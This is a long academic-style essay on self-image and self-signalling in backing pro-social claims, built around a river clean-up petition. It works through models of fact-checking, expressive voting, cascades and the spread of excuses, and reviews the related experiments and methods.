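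Wishful thinking can also work against a good cause. In one of Augias and Barreto's applications, a health agency promotes a preventive treatment. Skipping the treatment offers the best possible outcome, staying well without having to take it, but also has the most variable outcomes. In one numerical illustration, a Bayesian takes the treatment once she thinks there is a 27 per cent chance that the infection risk is high, while a wishful thinker with λ at 2 has to think the chance is 69 per cent.

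Senders seem to exploit what audiences want to believe. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) matched senders with receivers whose party's position either agreed with the truth or contradicted it. When he rewarded senders for being rated truthful, they became less truthful and sent false information that suited the receivers' politics. A company that wants to seem authentic may have the same incentive.

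### Whether the company can keep to its rule

Self-sufficiency requires the company to stay silent many times when a false claim would win a signature. With p = 0.6, s = 0.1 and a prior of 0.4, it passes up more than half of its chances to lie. It would rather make the false claim than stay silent once it knows its record isn't genuine.

Without commitment, r would be 1 and the woman would learn nothing from the announcement. She would sign only after a confirmation, and the company's profit would fall from 0.68 to 0.42. She would also do worse, making a mistake 34 per cent of the time instead of 28. At p = 0.9 commitment makes no difference, because the company lies at every opportunity anyway.

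Desai and Liu defend commitment with an idea from Lin and Liu. The public may not see how a sender chooses its messages, but it can often see how frequently the sender uses each one. Universities, for example, publish how many students get each grade. A rule is credible if the sender couldn't gain by secretly breaking it while keeping those frequencies the same.

The used-car dealer fails this test if good cars are worth more to him unsold. He could fail the good cars and pass the same number of bad ones, so buyers shouldn't trust his grades at all. A school passes the test if it prefers to place its best students, since swapping a strong student for a weak one would hurt it. The company earns the same from a signature whether or not the claim is true. Under self-sufficiency, it gains nothing by swapping true claims for false ones. Under complementarity, it loses by doing so, because the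 checker confirms fewer false claims than true ones.

This defence depends on the public seeing how often the company makes claims. In the self-sufficient example the company makes a claim on 68 per cent of occasions, so someone who followed it through dozens of Earth Days and oil spills would notice if it started to make one every time. A woman who reads only one announcement about a river can't tell how often the company makes claims. The defence therefore fits large brands that post about many causes much better than a company with one project.

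Min and Ederer study cases where the sender's commitment holds only with some probability. Their main results still hold if that probability is high enough. When it is low, better detection can leave the receiver worse off, because with it a sender who was too untrustworthy to persuade anyone can become just persuasive enough to exploit her.

### Who does the checking

Desai and Liu assume that the checker reports what it finds and that everybody knows p and q. Suppose instead that the checker sympathises with river causes and wrongly confirms 60 per cent of false claims, while the woman still thinks the rate is 30 per cent. If the company is relying on the checker, with p = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the probability that she backs a false claim doubles from 0.18 to 0.36. A self-sufficient company would not benefit from this bias, because she signs whatever the checker reports.

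She may find it hard to discover a fact-checker's bias. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois model fact-checkers who favour a party, and find that a strong bias towards the Democrats and a weak bias towards the Republicans can explain the same patterns. In Levkun (2022), *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, the checker has its own goals and decides whether investigating is worth the cost. It checks everything if the cost is below a certain level and nothing if the cost is higher, so a small rise could end checking altogether.

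The woman might also check for herself. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) studies receivers who can pay to learn the truth after hearing from a sender, who also pays to provide information. Checking can hurt the sender if a receiver who would have agreed finds bad news, but it can help if one who would have refused finds good news. When checking becomes cheaper, the sender may disclose less and rely more on receivers to check. In some cases, receivers then check more often but end up less well informed, and both they and the sender are worse off.

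### When backing a discredited claim no longer flatters

The fixed payoff s assumes that signing a claim the checker has disputed does as much for the woman's self-image as signing one it has confirmed. This is possible, since in the earlier example with uniformly distributed types, the payoff was the same at any belief. But if she also wants to see herself as a careful judge, signing a disputed claim could cancel that benefit.

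Suppose a negative report removes the payoff entirely. Her threshold after such a report returns to one half, while after a confirmation it is still (1−s)/2. K becomes 1 in the formula for self-sufficiency, and the formula for complementarity doesn't change. The table compares the two assumptions for s = 0.5 and a prior of 0.4.

| Checker's p | Payoff after a negative report | r | False claim made | False claim backed |
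|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Still 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | Still 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | None | 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

With the weaker checker, the change takes the woman out of the always-back zone and removes most of the false claims. With the better one, it makes self-sufficiency so demanding that the company relies on confirmations instead and lies whenever it can. She backs about as many false claims as before and now misses a tenth of the true ones. By this calculation, at least, a campaign to make people ashamed of supporting discredited claims would work best where checkers are poor.

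### What social media users said

Desai and Liu's preregistered survey of 201 social media users also asked about self-image. About 81 per cent said that supporting companies' pro-social messages reinforced, at least a little, their belief that they were people who cared about social causes, and 27 per cent said it did so "a lot" or "a great deal". Respondents answered similarly when asked whether engaging with such a message made them feel good about their values, beliefs or identity.

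People also said they would respond to a fact-checker, and more strongly to a dispute than to a confirmation. Forty-five per cent said a dispute would make them a lot or a great deal less likely to engage with a message, while 34 per cent said a confirmation would make them that much more likely to engage. This fits a checker with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, whose disputes are much stronger evidence than its confirmations, but it also fits people simply hating to be fooled.

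Just over half of respondents said they would support a message without knowing whether it was genuine if it came from a leader or company they strongly admired, compared with 70 per cent if they strongly believed in the cause. Admiration could make them more confident that the message is genuine, lower the threshold they apply to it, or do both. The question doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

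The survey supports the assumption that many people connect such messages with their self-image. It can't show that this is why people back the messages, since they may feel good afterwards without having done it for that reason. Likes, shares and comments are also mostly public, so some of the good feeling may come from how respondents look to friends. Nobody asked respondents how much they would mind having backed a false claim. Because s is measured against that, the answers don't give a value for s. The survey also covered only the audience, so testing whether companies choose between self-sufficiency and complementarity would require data on what they claim, how often the claims are false, and how both change when a better checker arrives.

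## When many people decide whether to back the same claim

The threshold of (1−s)/2 assumes that the woman bears the full loss from her mistakes. Petitions and ballots are different, because the result is usually the same whatever she does. Suppose the town council will endorse the clean-up if enough people sign, and let π be the probability that her signature decides the matter. Signing then brings s − π(1−b) and refusing brings −πb, so she signs when her belief is at least

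b* = (π − s)/(2π)

or at any belief if s is larger than π. This is the one-person threshold with s/π in place of s. Even a tiny self-image payoff can therefore matter a great deal, as the table shows for s = 0.01.

| Chance of deciding the result, π | Threshold b* | Evidence equivalent K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0 | No limit |

At π = 0.02, a payoff one hundredth as large as the loss from a mistake has the same effect as a confirmation from the checker. In national elections, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is far smaller. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, cite an estimate of 1 in 60 million for the average voter in the 2008 US presidential election.

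People can therefore jointly produce a result that none of them would choose alone. If everyone in the town thinks the claim has a one-third chance of being true and π is 0.02, everyone signs, and the council endorses a claim that the whole town thinks is probably false. The economist Gordon Tullock described a similar case in 1971. A man who would never give $100 to a charity may vote to tax everyone $100 for it, because his vote costs him $100 only if it is decisive.

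Low thresholds can also reinforce themselves. Suppose 101 people decide by majority. If each signs with probability 0.5, a given signature has about an 8 per cent chance of being decisive. If each signs with probability 0.7, the chance falls to about 1 in 77,000, and this drop lowers everyone's threshold further.

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky developed this reasoning in 1993 into what economists call the low-cost theory of expressive voting. It depends on what the voter minds. If she cares about everyone the result affects, her stakes grow with the size of the electorate while her chance of deciding the result shrinks, and the two may roughly cancel. She may also mind having endorsed a sham even if her signature changed nothing. Let g be the part of each loss that doesn't depend on the result. The threshold is then

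b* = 1/2 − s/[2(π + g)]

With s at 0.01 and g at 0.05, it never falls below 0.4, however small π becomes.

### Whether an inconsequential act can improve self-image

One objection to the low-cost theory is that the woman shouldn't learn much about herself from an easy act that changes nothing. If anyone would sign, signing is no evidence that she cares, and the payoff s should shrink along with π.

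We can test this with the earlier model of the free signature, in which women care to different degrees. The loss from backing a sham is 1, and the loss from ignoring a real clean-up is v, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. We multiply both losses by π, set the self-image weight μ at 0.01 and the belief at one third, and assume that half of the women never see the form and don't later remember whether they did.

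| π | Women who sign, of those who see the form | Self-image payoff s | s/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.0067 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 70% | 0.0046 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 97% | 0.0006 | 0.64 |

The payoff shrinks to about a fifteenth of its original size. This happens because so many women sign, which means the payoff can't fall so far that they stop signing. Behaviour depends on s/π, which keeps rising.

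The objection is more damaging if something unrelated to caring also affects who signs. Suppose half of the women have v = 2 and half have v = 0, and they also like or dislike filling in forms by an amount spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. At π = 0.02, caring women are about 13 percentage points more likely to sign, and the payoff s is about 0.0027. At π = 0.002, the difference is only 1.3 points and s is 0.00027. The ratio s/π is 0.13 in both cases, so making the signature less consequential doesn't increase the influence of self-image relative to that of the consequences.

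Theory therefore doesn't settle whether people support causes more readily when their support is unlikely to matter. The answer depends on how much of the variation in who signs comes from differences in how much people care about the cause.

### Experiments on votes that rarely count

Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, tested the low-cost theory on 220 people in classrooms. Each had about $10 and voted on a proposal to donate the money to charity. In one version, if at least half voted yes, everyone's money went to the charity, including the money of people who had voted no. A yes vote therefore cost a voter money only if it tipped the result. In another version, only those who had voted yes would pay. Tyran also varied the share of votes the proposal needed, from 1 to 99 per cent, and asked people how they expected others to vote.

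In the first version, the more approval people expected from others, the more likely they were to approve. The low-cost theory predicts a different pattern. Someone who expects 90 per cent approval will lose her money whatever she does, and someone who expects 10 per cent will keep it, so both should approve more readily than someone who expects a close result.

An earlier version of the paper, *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, suggests that expectations changed the benefits of expressive voting but not its costs. Self-image could produce this pattern, because refusing looks worse when most people approve. But people may also like to be on the winning side, and those who favour giving may assume that others do too.

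Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, found more support for the theory. Active voters earned more from one option, but the other was fairer and had a larger total payoff. They could vote for either at a small cost or abstain for free. The experimenters picked one active voter at random and carried out that person's choice, so the voters knew their chance of deciding the result, which ranged from 9 to 100 per cent. As this chance fell, those who voted were more likely to choose the fairer option, although fewer than half did so overall.

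Part of this shift came from abstention. As the chance that a vote would count fell, selfish votes declined more steeply than fair votes rose. Someone who wants only the extra money has little reason to pay for a vote that is unlikely to count, so a larger share of the remaining votes can be ethical even if few people have changed their minds. The experiment was also fairly small, with 104 participants.

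Moses Shayo and Alon Harel (2012) varied the chance much more widely, from 24 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. Voters divided $50 within a group. To detect careless choices, Shayo and Harel included an option that was worse for others without helping the voter. The share voting for an equal division rose from 29 to 40 per cent as the chance fell, but the difference was only weakly significant.

At a 0.01 per cent chance, even the whole $50 has an expected value of half a cent, yet 60 per cent of people still didn't vote for equality. If voting for equality improved their self-image at all, either the improvement was worth less than half a cent to them or they didn't work out how little they were giving up. Observers with no money at stake voted for equality at least 75 per cent of the time, so most people apparently considered it the better choice when they had nothing to lose.

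Other studies are divided:

- Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014) had 459 people vote on whether to equalise their endowments. About half of all choices favoured equality, and the chance of being decisive made no difference.
- Ivo Bischoff and Henrik Egbert (2013) ran eight votes on charitable donations with 418 people. People approved more often when they thought they were unlikely to be decisive, when they considered the charity important, and when it was popular with others.
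- Jean-Robert Tyran and Rupert Sausgruber found that rich voters who thought they were decisive were no less willing to redistribute money to a poor one.

Of the nine studies that Tyran and Wagner count, two clearly support the low-cost theory, three support it weakly and four don't support it. They point out that both usual designs have drawbacks. Adding voters makes each one less likely to be decisive, but it also changes how many people the result affects. Picking one voter at random to decide the result controls the chance of being decisive exactly, but it draws unusual attention to probabilities and gives the chosen voter full responsibility, whereas people in an ordinary vote can feel they share it.

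These experiments test whether people get a payoff that doesn't depend on the result, which is a broader claim than self-signalling. Critics have called such payoffs ad hoc. Borah (2019), in *Voting Expressively*, responds by deriving them from people's wish to interpret their own choices as moral. Tyran and Wagner note that most of the literature implicitly has self-image in mind, but doubt that voting is the most natural way for people to express their identity to themselves.

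### A Swiss ballot on cows' horns

Tyran later helped to test that link directly. In November 2018, Swiss voters considered an initiative to subsidise farmers who let their cattle keep their horns. Opponents argued that the farmers would tie their animals up instead, so the policy might not help the animals. For *Self-signaling in voting* (2024), Mechtenberg, Perino and colleagues told a random group of voters before the vote about research linking kindness to animals with kindness to people. This gave them no information about whether the policy would work, but it gave them a reason to think that a yes vote revealed more about their character.

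Among the 768 people who later reported how they had voted, 40.0 per cent of those who received the message voted yes, compared with 36.4 per cent of those who received none. The difference was 6.8 percentage points after allowing for earlier attitudes and other characteristics. Another message, meant to weaken the connection, said that people who care about animals aren't necessarily kind-hearted. It had no detectable effect.

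The message also made people agree more with the arguments for the initiative. This increase in agreement accounted for 16 to 32 per cent of the effect on voting in the analyses with controls. The message didn't change which arguments people chose to read, and 79 per cent read both sides. So it appears to have changed people's beliefs, and perhaps their thresholds too. The change in beliefs is closer to wishful thinking than to the basic model of self-signalling.

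The result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the low-cost theory. In a national ballot π is close to zero, so any fixed payoff should already have brought a voter's threshold to zero, and a larger payoff should change nothing. Voters must have minded something that didn't depend on the ballot's outcome. Mechtenberg and colleagues describe a voter who dislikes the thought of merely helping some farmers to get subsidies. In the formula above, g represents this kind of dislike, and when g is large enough, a larger payoff lowers the threshold further. Mechtenberg and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, including that the message drew attention to animal welfare or that participants wanted to please the researchers.

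### Learning from earlier signatures

The woman may also learn about the company from other people's choices. Suppose the form lists every earlier visitor's choice in order, without names. Each visitor has some private evidence about the company, reads the list and decides whether to sign. If signing improves visitors' self-image, they sign more readily, so later visitors can infer less from each signature about whether the claim is true.

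Gradwohl and colleagues study these two effects together. In their model, people take turns choosing between two accounts. Here, the account that carries the payoff s is the one in which the company is telling the truth. Everyone has the same payoffs, knows s and updates by Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose that both accounts are equally likely at first, and that visitors' beliefs after seeing their private evidence are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Without an expressive payoff, the first visitor signs if her belief is above 0.5. If she signs, the next visitor knows only that her belief was between 0.5 and 0.75, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.67. If s is 0.25, the first visitor signs at any belief above 0.375. She is now 75 per cent likely to sign instead of 50, but her signature has a likelihood ratio of only 1.29. A refusal becomes stronger evidence against the claim,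 with a ratio of 0.45 instead of 0.6.

Eventually the list becomes so one-sided that nobody's private evidence can change her choice. Everyone then chooses alike, so later choices add no information. Economists call this a cascade. In the example, the strongest private evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 in either direction. Without an expressive payoff, everyone signs once the list alone supports a belief of 3/4, because even the worst private evidence would lower a visitor's belief only to one half. Everyone refuses once the list alone supports a belief of 1/4.

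As with self-image, the average final belief must equal the starting belief, here 1/2, so the final belief is 3/4 half of the time and 1/4 the other half. A quarter of the cascades in favour of signing are mistaken, which is one eighth of all cases. Since the claim is false in half of all cases, people end up signing one in four false claims.

If s is 1/4, K is 5/3. Everyone now signs once the list supports a belief of 9/14, and everyone refuses only when that belief falls to 1/6. The average belief must remain 1/2, so the list ends at 9/14 in 70 per cent of cases. The claim is false in five in fourteen of these cases, so everyone ends up signing a false claim in a quarter of all cases, or half of the cases in which the claim is false.

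The table adds a larger payoff.

| Payoff s | Chance that the claim is true if everyone ends up signing | Everyone ends up signing a false claim | Everyone ends up refusing a true claim | Wrong consensus, averaged over true and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 9/14 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 9/16 | 75% | 4% | 39% |

A payoff of 0.25 doubles the risk of a false consensus in favour of the company, but it raises the overall risk of a wrong consensus by only 5 percentage points, because people reject fewer genuine clean-ups. Once s reaches 0.5, every visitor signs whatever her evidence, so the number of signatures provides no information about the company.

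These visitors know that self-image makes people sign, and they discount every signature accordingly. If they didn't know about the self-image payoff, they would treat the first signature as evidence with a ratio of 1.67 instead of the correct 1.29, and they would trust the list too much.

### When a larger payoff makes the consensus more reliable

These calculations assume that the list approaches the point where a cascade begins without jumping past it. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that this holds if strong private evidence is no more common than weak evidence. More exactly, the condition is that the density of the beliefs that private evidence would produce from a starting belief of one half never rises with distance from one half.

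The results can reverse if strong evidence is more common. Suppose each visitor privately sees the result of a test of the company's claim. The test is 75 per cent accurate with probability 2/7 and 90 per cent accurate with probability 5/7. The visitor knows how accurate her test is, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, 3, 1/3 or 1/9.

When s is 3/7, the first visitor signs only if her test was favourable. Her signature has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the next visitor's belief to 6/7. The next visitor then signs even if a 90 per cent accurate test goes against the company, so a single signature starts a cascade.

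When s is 7/13, the first visitor also signs if a 75 per cent accurate test went against the company, so her signature now multiplies the odds by only 2.6. The next visitor would still refuse after an unfavourable result from a 90 per cent accurate test, so her decision still depends on her evidence. If she signs too, the odds reach 6.76 to 1, which is higher than the 6 to 1 at which everyone stopped learning under the smaller payoff.

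Over all possible sequences, raising the payoff reduces the chance that everyone ends up signing a false claim from 16.3 to 15.6 per cent. The chance that the claim is true when everyone signs rises from 85.7 to 86.3 per cent, and the chance that everyone refuses a true claim falls from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. The longer record is also more informative in Blackwell's sense.

The improvements are small, but they don't depend on the exact payoffs. Any payoff between 0.34 and 0.49 gives the same results as 3/7, and any between 0.51 and 0.55 gives the same results as 7/13.

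A large enough increase in the payoff always restores the usual result, as long as the first visitor still responds to her evidence. Gradwohl and colleagues define κ (kappa) as the largest factor by which the odds can overshoot the point where a cascade begins. It depends only on the private evidence, and is at least 1 but smaller than the strongest likelihood ratio. If a higher payoff raises K by more than a factor of κ, a false consensus in favour of the company becomes more likely and a consensus to sign becomes less reliable.

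In the example with four kinds of evidence, κ is 2.6. Raising s from 3/7 to 7/13 multiplies K by 1.33, so a reversal is still possible. Raising it to 3/4 multiplies K by 2.8, which rules out a reversal. Between these two values of s, the bound doesn't determine the direction, because exceeding κ is sufficient to prevent a reversal but may not be necessary.

Gradwohl and colleagues take the expressive payoff as given rather than deriving it from self-image. Their visitors all have the same preferences, so a visitor's choice can be used to infer her evidence but not her character. Deriving s would require visitors who care to different degrees. Someone reading the list would then have to work out whether an earlier visitor signed because she had good evidence or because she cared a lot about rivers, which would further change what each signature was worth.

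The payoff might also change as the list grows, since honour shrinks and stigma grows when more people sign. Differences in preferences could keep learning going too, because an unusually sceptical visitor may still respond to her evidence after others have stopped. Gradwohl and colleagues cite work by Jacob Goeree and colleagues in which this happens. Their own results are therefore best read as showing how a fixed payoff affects a public record.

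### Telling others how much good an act does

People also tell each other why a cause is or isn't worth supporting. What they say affects how others judge them as well as what others do.

*Casting Doubt* (Foerster and van der Weele, 2021) models a sender who has imperfect information about how much good a costly act does. She describes her information to a receiver, truthfully or not, and then both decide whether to act. The receiver can't check the message but sees what the sender does. The sender has a reason to exaggerate the good, since this may persuade the receiver to act, and a reason to play it down, since this excuses her if she does nothing. Foerster and van der Weele call these motives persuasion and justification, and they found evidence of both in an experiment on charitable giving. When the sender's choice was more visible, senders were more likely to report that giving did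 little good, and receivers gave less as a result.

Publishing the names of donors may therefore have a hidden downside. It puts pressure on people to give, but those who still don't give have more reason to tell others that the charity is ineffective.

Receivers may be swayed by such excuses even when they know that the sender may have made them up. In the two-type donation example, a caring woman's threshold is 0.4. Suppose that she is the receiver and starts with a belief of one half, that caring senders tell the truth about whether the claim holds, and that uncaring senders, who are half of the total, always say it is false. A negative message then has a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and lowers her belief to one third. This is below her threshold, so she does not donate, though she otherwise would have. If the claim is true, she gets a negative message half of the time.

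This motive concerns social image rather than self-signalling, because it depends on what somebody else will think. The two can still work together, since someone who has persuaded a friend that the charity is useless may find it easier to believe it herself.

### How excuses and appeals spread

Bénabou and colleagues extend the analysis from a pair of people to a long chain. Some people in the chain are active. They must choose whether to do a good deed, and the next person sees their choice. The others are passive and have no such choice to make, so their own morality isn't in question. In the river case, the active people are those the company asks for a donation. Each person may hear an argument independently, with probability x, or from the person before her, and then decides whether to pass it on. The arguments are always persuasive to those who hear them, unlike the messages in Foerster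 and van der Weele's model.

Besides excuses, people can share what Bénabou and colleagues call responsibility arguments, which give those who care a reason to act. Passive people share responsibility arguments when doing so might change what others do, and they never share excuses. Active people have mixed motives, because sharing an excuse protects their image but also gives the next person a reason to decline.

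Which arguments change behaviour depends on what a caring person does when she has heard no arguments. If she donates by default, only excuses change what people do. All active people repeat them, and nobody bothers to repeat responsibility arguments. If she declines by default, only responsibility arguments change what people do. Caring people pass them on even when doing so adds nothing to their reputation, while uncaring people keep quiet so that they can plead ignorance. Excuses still circulate in this case because they protect people's image.

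Let λ be the probability that the next person is of the same kind, active or passive. When donating is the default, repeating an excuse stops an average of

(1−x)λh / [1 − (1−x)λ]

later donations, where h is here the share of caring people. With x = 0.2 and h = 0.5, one repetition stops a third of a donation if λ is 0.5 and 1.3 donations if λ is 0.9.

A caring person takes this harm into account. In the donation example, an excuse is worth 0.2 to someone who declines. Suppose λ is 0.9. If the excuse lowers people's belief to 0.1, repeating it does 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13 of harm, so she repeats it. If the excuse is weaker and leaves a belief of 0.2, the harm is 0.26, so she keeps it to herself. She is more reluctant to start spreading an excuse when others would repeat it more readily. The effect is the opposite for responsibility arguments, because sharing them is more worthwhile when others are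 likely to pass them on.

The next table shows how many people know each argument when it is in circulation, again with x = 0.2 and h = 0.5. The figures for responsibility arguments assume that declining is the default.

| λ | Active people who know the excuse | Passive people who know the excuse | Active people who know the responsibility argument | Passive people who know the responsibility argument |
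|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 36% | 53% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 26% | 41% | 77% |

Mixing active and passive people increases donations under either default. When donating is the default and an excuse is circulating, the caring people who still donate are those who haven't heard it. Their share is 80 per cent if active and passive people alternate (λ = 0) but 29 per cent if λ is 0.9. When declining is the default, the caring people who donate are those who have heard a responsibility argument, and their share falls from 53 to 41 per cent with the same increase in λ. Bénabou and colleagues describe passive people as "firewalls" against excuses and "relays" for responsibility arguments.

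Donations and agreement are highest under different patterns. Active and passive people are equally well informed when λ is 0.5. Strict alternation leads to more donations, but it makes passive people more likely than active ones to know the excuse, because passive people always hear from someone with a reason to repeat it. When the groups are highly segregated, active people mostly hear excuses and passive people mostly hear why those excuses are wrong.

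People may also segregate themselves, because active people prefer to listen to other active people, who are more likely to supply an excuse and less likely to tell them anything that makes refusing harder. More news coverage (a higher x) reduces good behaviour when donating is the default, because more people learn of excuses, and increases it when declining is the default.

The river petition has few passive people in this sense, since anyone can sign it. It is also anonymous, so a woman who refuses doesn't need to explain herself to the next person. The chain better describes donations that friends discuss, and disputes about one group's conduct when another group bears the consequences. Bénabou and colleagues' main example is how a majority treats a minority, where each group may hear mostly the arguments that suit it.

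## Measuring the shift and ruling out other explanations

Two women read the same announcement. One assigns the claim a probability of 0.5 and has a self-image payoff of 0.5. The other assigns it a probability of 0.75 and has no self-image payoff. Both sign, and they would also act the same way as each other if they first heard from a checker with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3.

| | Lower threshold | Rosier belief |
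|---|---|---|
| Belief before the report | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Support threshold | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Belief after a confirmation | 0.75 (signs) | 0.90 (signs) |
| Belief after a negative report | 0.125 (refuses) | 0.30 (refuses) |

The same is true of any other evidence. If its likelihood ratio is L, the first woman's odds become L, and she signs if they are at least 1 to 3. The second woman's odds become 3L, and she signs if they are at least even. Both therefore sign when L is at least one third, so we could not tell from their choices, however many we observed, which of them has the lower threshold. Gradwohl and colleagues show that the same holds for a sequence of people who learn from one another. A payoff that everyone knows about produces the same pattern of endorsements as shifting the prior odds by a factor of K.

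If both women's beliefs are accurate, half of the claims that the first woman signs without a checker are true, compared with three quarters for the second. A researcher who later learned which companies had paid could use this difference. But if the second woman is too optimistic, it may be that only half of her claims are true too, so the researcher still needs to know what each woman believed.

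### Paying for honest beliefs

An experimenter can ask each woman how likely the claim is to be true and pay her for accuracy. Under one common rule, a woman who reports a probability r earns £2 × [1 − (1−r)²] if the claim is true and £2 × (1 − r²) if it is false. She expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. If both women answer honestly, one will report 0.5 and the other 0.75.

Exaggerating costs little under this rule. A participant who believes b but reports r loses an average of £2 × (r − b)². Suppose a woman signed although she thought the claim had only a one-in-three chance of being true, and she would rather not admit that she backed a claim she thinks is probably false. Reporting 0.6 costs her only 14p. If avoiding the admission is worth more than that to her, she exaggerates, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that she signed because she trusted the company.

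Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, found that people give self-flattering answers even when these cost them money. They distinguish the deep belief that drives a person's choices, the belief she states, and the belief she experiences afterwards. If she can't observe her deep belief directly, her statement becomes evidence of it, so she has a reason to state what she would like to be true.

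In their experiment, 85 subjects classified ambiguous written characters as male or female. Later they went through the characters again, this time guessing the sex of each one before seeing it and then classifying it. One group could win a $40 bonus for accurate classifications and the other for accurate guesses. Classifying a character as male could make an earlier guess of "male" seem correct, but it couldn't change whether the guess was correct.

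When a guess contradicted a subject's original classification, the subject changed the classification to match the guess 40 per cent of the time in the first group and 49 per cent in the second. When the guess agreed with the original classification, subjects changed it only 22 per cent of the time in the first group and 16 per cent in the second. Random inconsistency would not produce such a large gap, or make it grow when the bonus depended on the guesses.

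Their model contains the same threshold as the river example. After guessing "male", a subject classifies the character as male if the probability she gives to this is at least (1−s)/2, where

s = λaΔ/c

Here a is the reward for a correct guess, c is the reward for a correct classification, λ is the weight she puts on good news, and Δ is how much more likely "male" seems to her after she answers "male" than after she answers "female". A larger reward for guessing therefore lowers the threshold, and a larger reward for classifying raises it towards one half.

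The most biased subjects were the most accurate at first, with 66.2 per cent correct, but their accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent in the second round. Moderately biased subjects became more confident after confirming their guesses, but the most biased subjects didn't. So what a person says they believe may differ from the belief behind their choice and from what they feel after saying it.

As a safeguard, the experimenter can show the same evidence to people who won't have the chance to sign, and pay them for accuracy too. If they report one third and the signers report 0.58, the signers have probably talked themselves into trusting the company. The experimenter could also ask for beliefs before the choice, but a participant who has just written down "one third" may find it harder to sign. Asking half of the participants before the choice and half after it would show whether the timing matters.

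A better solution is to tell the woman the probability that a company's claim is true. The experimenter says that 30 of the 100 companies on a list really pay for clean-ups, draws one at random, and asks whether she would back its claim. Repeating this with other numbers finds the lowest probability at which she would. The method works only if she accepts the stated number, so a few paid questions about her belief are still a useful check. De Rooij and colleagues used a similar method to find their tuberculosis thresholds, asking doctors to decide whether to treat hypothetical patients.

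Experimenters shouldn't assume that people always distort their beliefs when it suits them. Bénabou and Henkel describe a 2015 experiment by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues in which people with more to gain from treating another player selfishly were more likely to think that player had been selfish towards them. Three studies published between 2020 and 2023 generally found no such distortion.

### Telling self-image from confirmation bias

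Beliefs also help to distinguish a self-image payoff from confirmation bias. In Desai and Liu's version of the bias, a woman discounts all new evidence. If her bias is 0.5 and her initial belief is 0.65, a negative report from the checker lowers her belief only to 0.55, and she still signs. A woman without the bias would lower her belief further after the same report, but she would also sign if her self-image payoff were at least 0.58.

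The two explanations make opposite predictions about sceptics. With a starting belief of one third, the biased woman refuses to sign even after a confirming report, which raises her belief only to 0.42. With the same starting belief, the woman with the self-image payoff signs without waiting for the report. An experiment on confirmation bias should therefore include people who start out doubting the company and measure their beliefs before and after the report.

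Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel (2022) used a similar contrast to study beliefs about intelligence. As Bénabou and Henkel explain, subjects estimated whether they were in the top half of their group on an IQ test and then saw the estimates of someone in the same half. Pessimists moved their estimates a long way towards those of optimists, while optimists hardly changed theirs. If people simply clung to their first opinions, the pessimists would have resisted changing theirs too. The asymmetry disappeared when the estimates were about a random number instead of intelligence.

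### Removing the audience

To rule out social image, an experimenter has to make sure nobody else can learn what the woman chose. In a double-blind experiment, even the experimenter can't connect choices or payments with names. If the woman's threshold is low in public but returns to one half in private, she was concerned about what others would think of her.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) offered Pakistani men money to thank the US government. A significant fraction refused in private. Bénabou and Henkel point out that fewer men refused when their answers were public. Fear that their private answers would be exposed therefore can't explain the refusals.

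Gneezy, Gneezy and colleagues (2012), in *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity and Self-Signaling in Markets*, studied 257 diners at a Vienna restaurant where customers decide what to pay. Some paid the person at the counter, and others paid privately by putting their money in an envelope and dropping it into a box. Among diners who had no information about what others paid, those who paid at the counter gave an average of €4.66, and those who used the envelope gave €0.71 more. Diners who knew that the average payment on an earlier day had been €6 paid about the same either way.

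If diners had wanted to impress the owner, they would have paid more when watched, but they paid less. Gneezy and colleagues suggest that paying while watched feels like an obligation, so it gives diners less reason to think themselves fair. But the envelopes also contained €20 in change, and diners may have responded to being trusted with it. The effect was smaller after allowing for diners' age. Gneezy and colleagues present the result as proof that an audience can sometimes reduce payments, not as a general rule.

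Privacy doesn't completely remove the wish to please the experimenter, since participants may try to behave as the instructions seem to want. Bénabou and Henkel recommend two further checks:

- Contact participants again later with a survey that looks unrelated. If the effect was only an attempt to please, it should disappear.
- Tell some participants outright what the experimenter expects. If this changes their answers about as much as the real treatment did, the treatment may have worked by hinting at the expected answer.

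Florian Schneider's 2022 experiment on consumer goods included the second check. He told some participants that he expected them to state lower prices than usual, and this had no effect.

### Changing what the choice reveals

A low threshold in private could still come from a fixed warm glow rather than self-signalling. To distinguish them, the experimenter changes what signing reveals about the signer while keeping the claim, the evidence and the consequences the same. A fixed warm glow should then have the same effect as before.

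In the first illustration of the signature, the woman's self-image is 0.42 higher if she signs than if she refuses, because she thinks caring people are twice as likely to sign. If a unit of self-image is worth 0.6 to her, s is 0.25 and her threshold is 0.375. The experimenter then shows her that both kinds of people sign equally often. She can no longer learn anything about herself from signing, so her threshold should rise to 0.5. If it stays at 0.375, her payoff is something other than self-image, or she didn't believe the new information.

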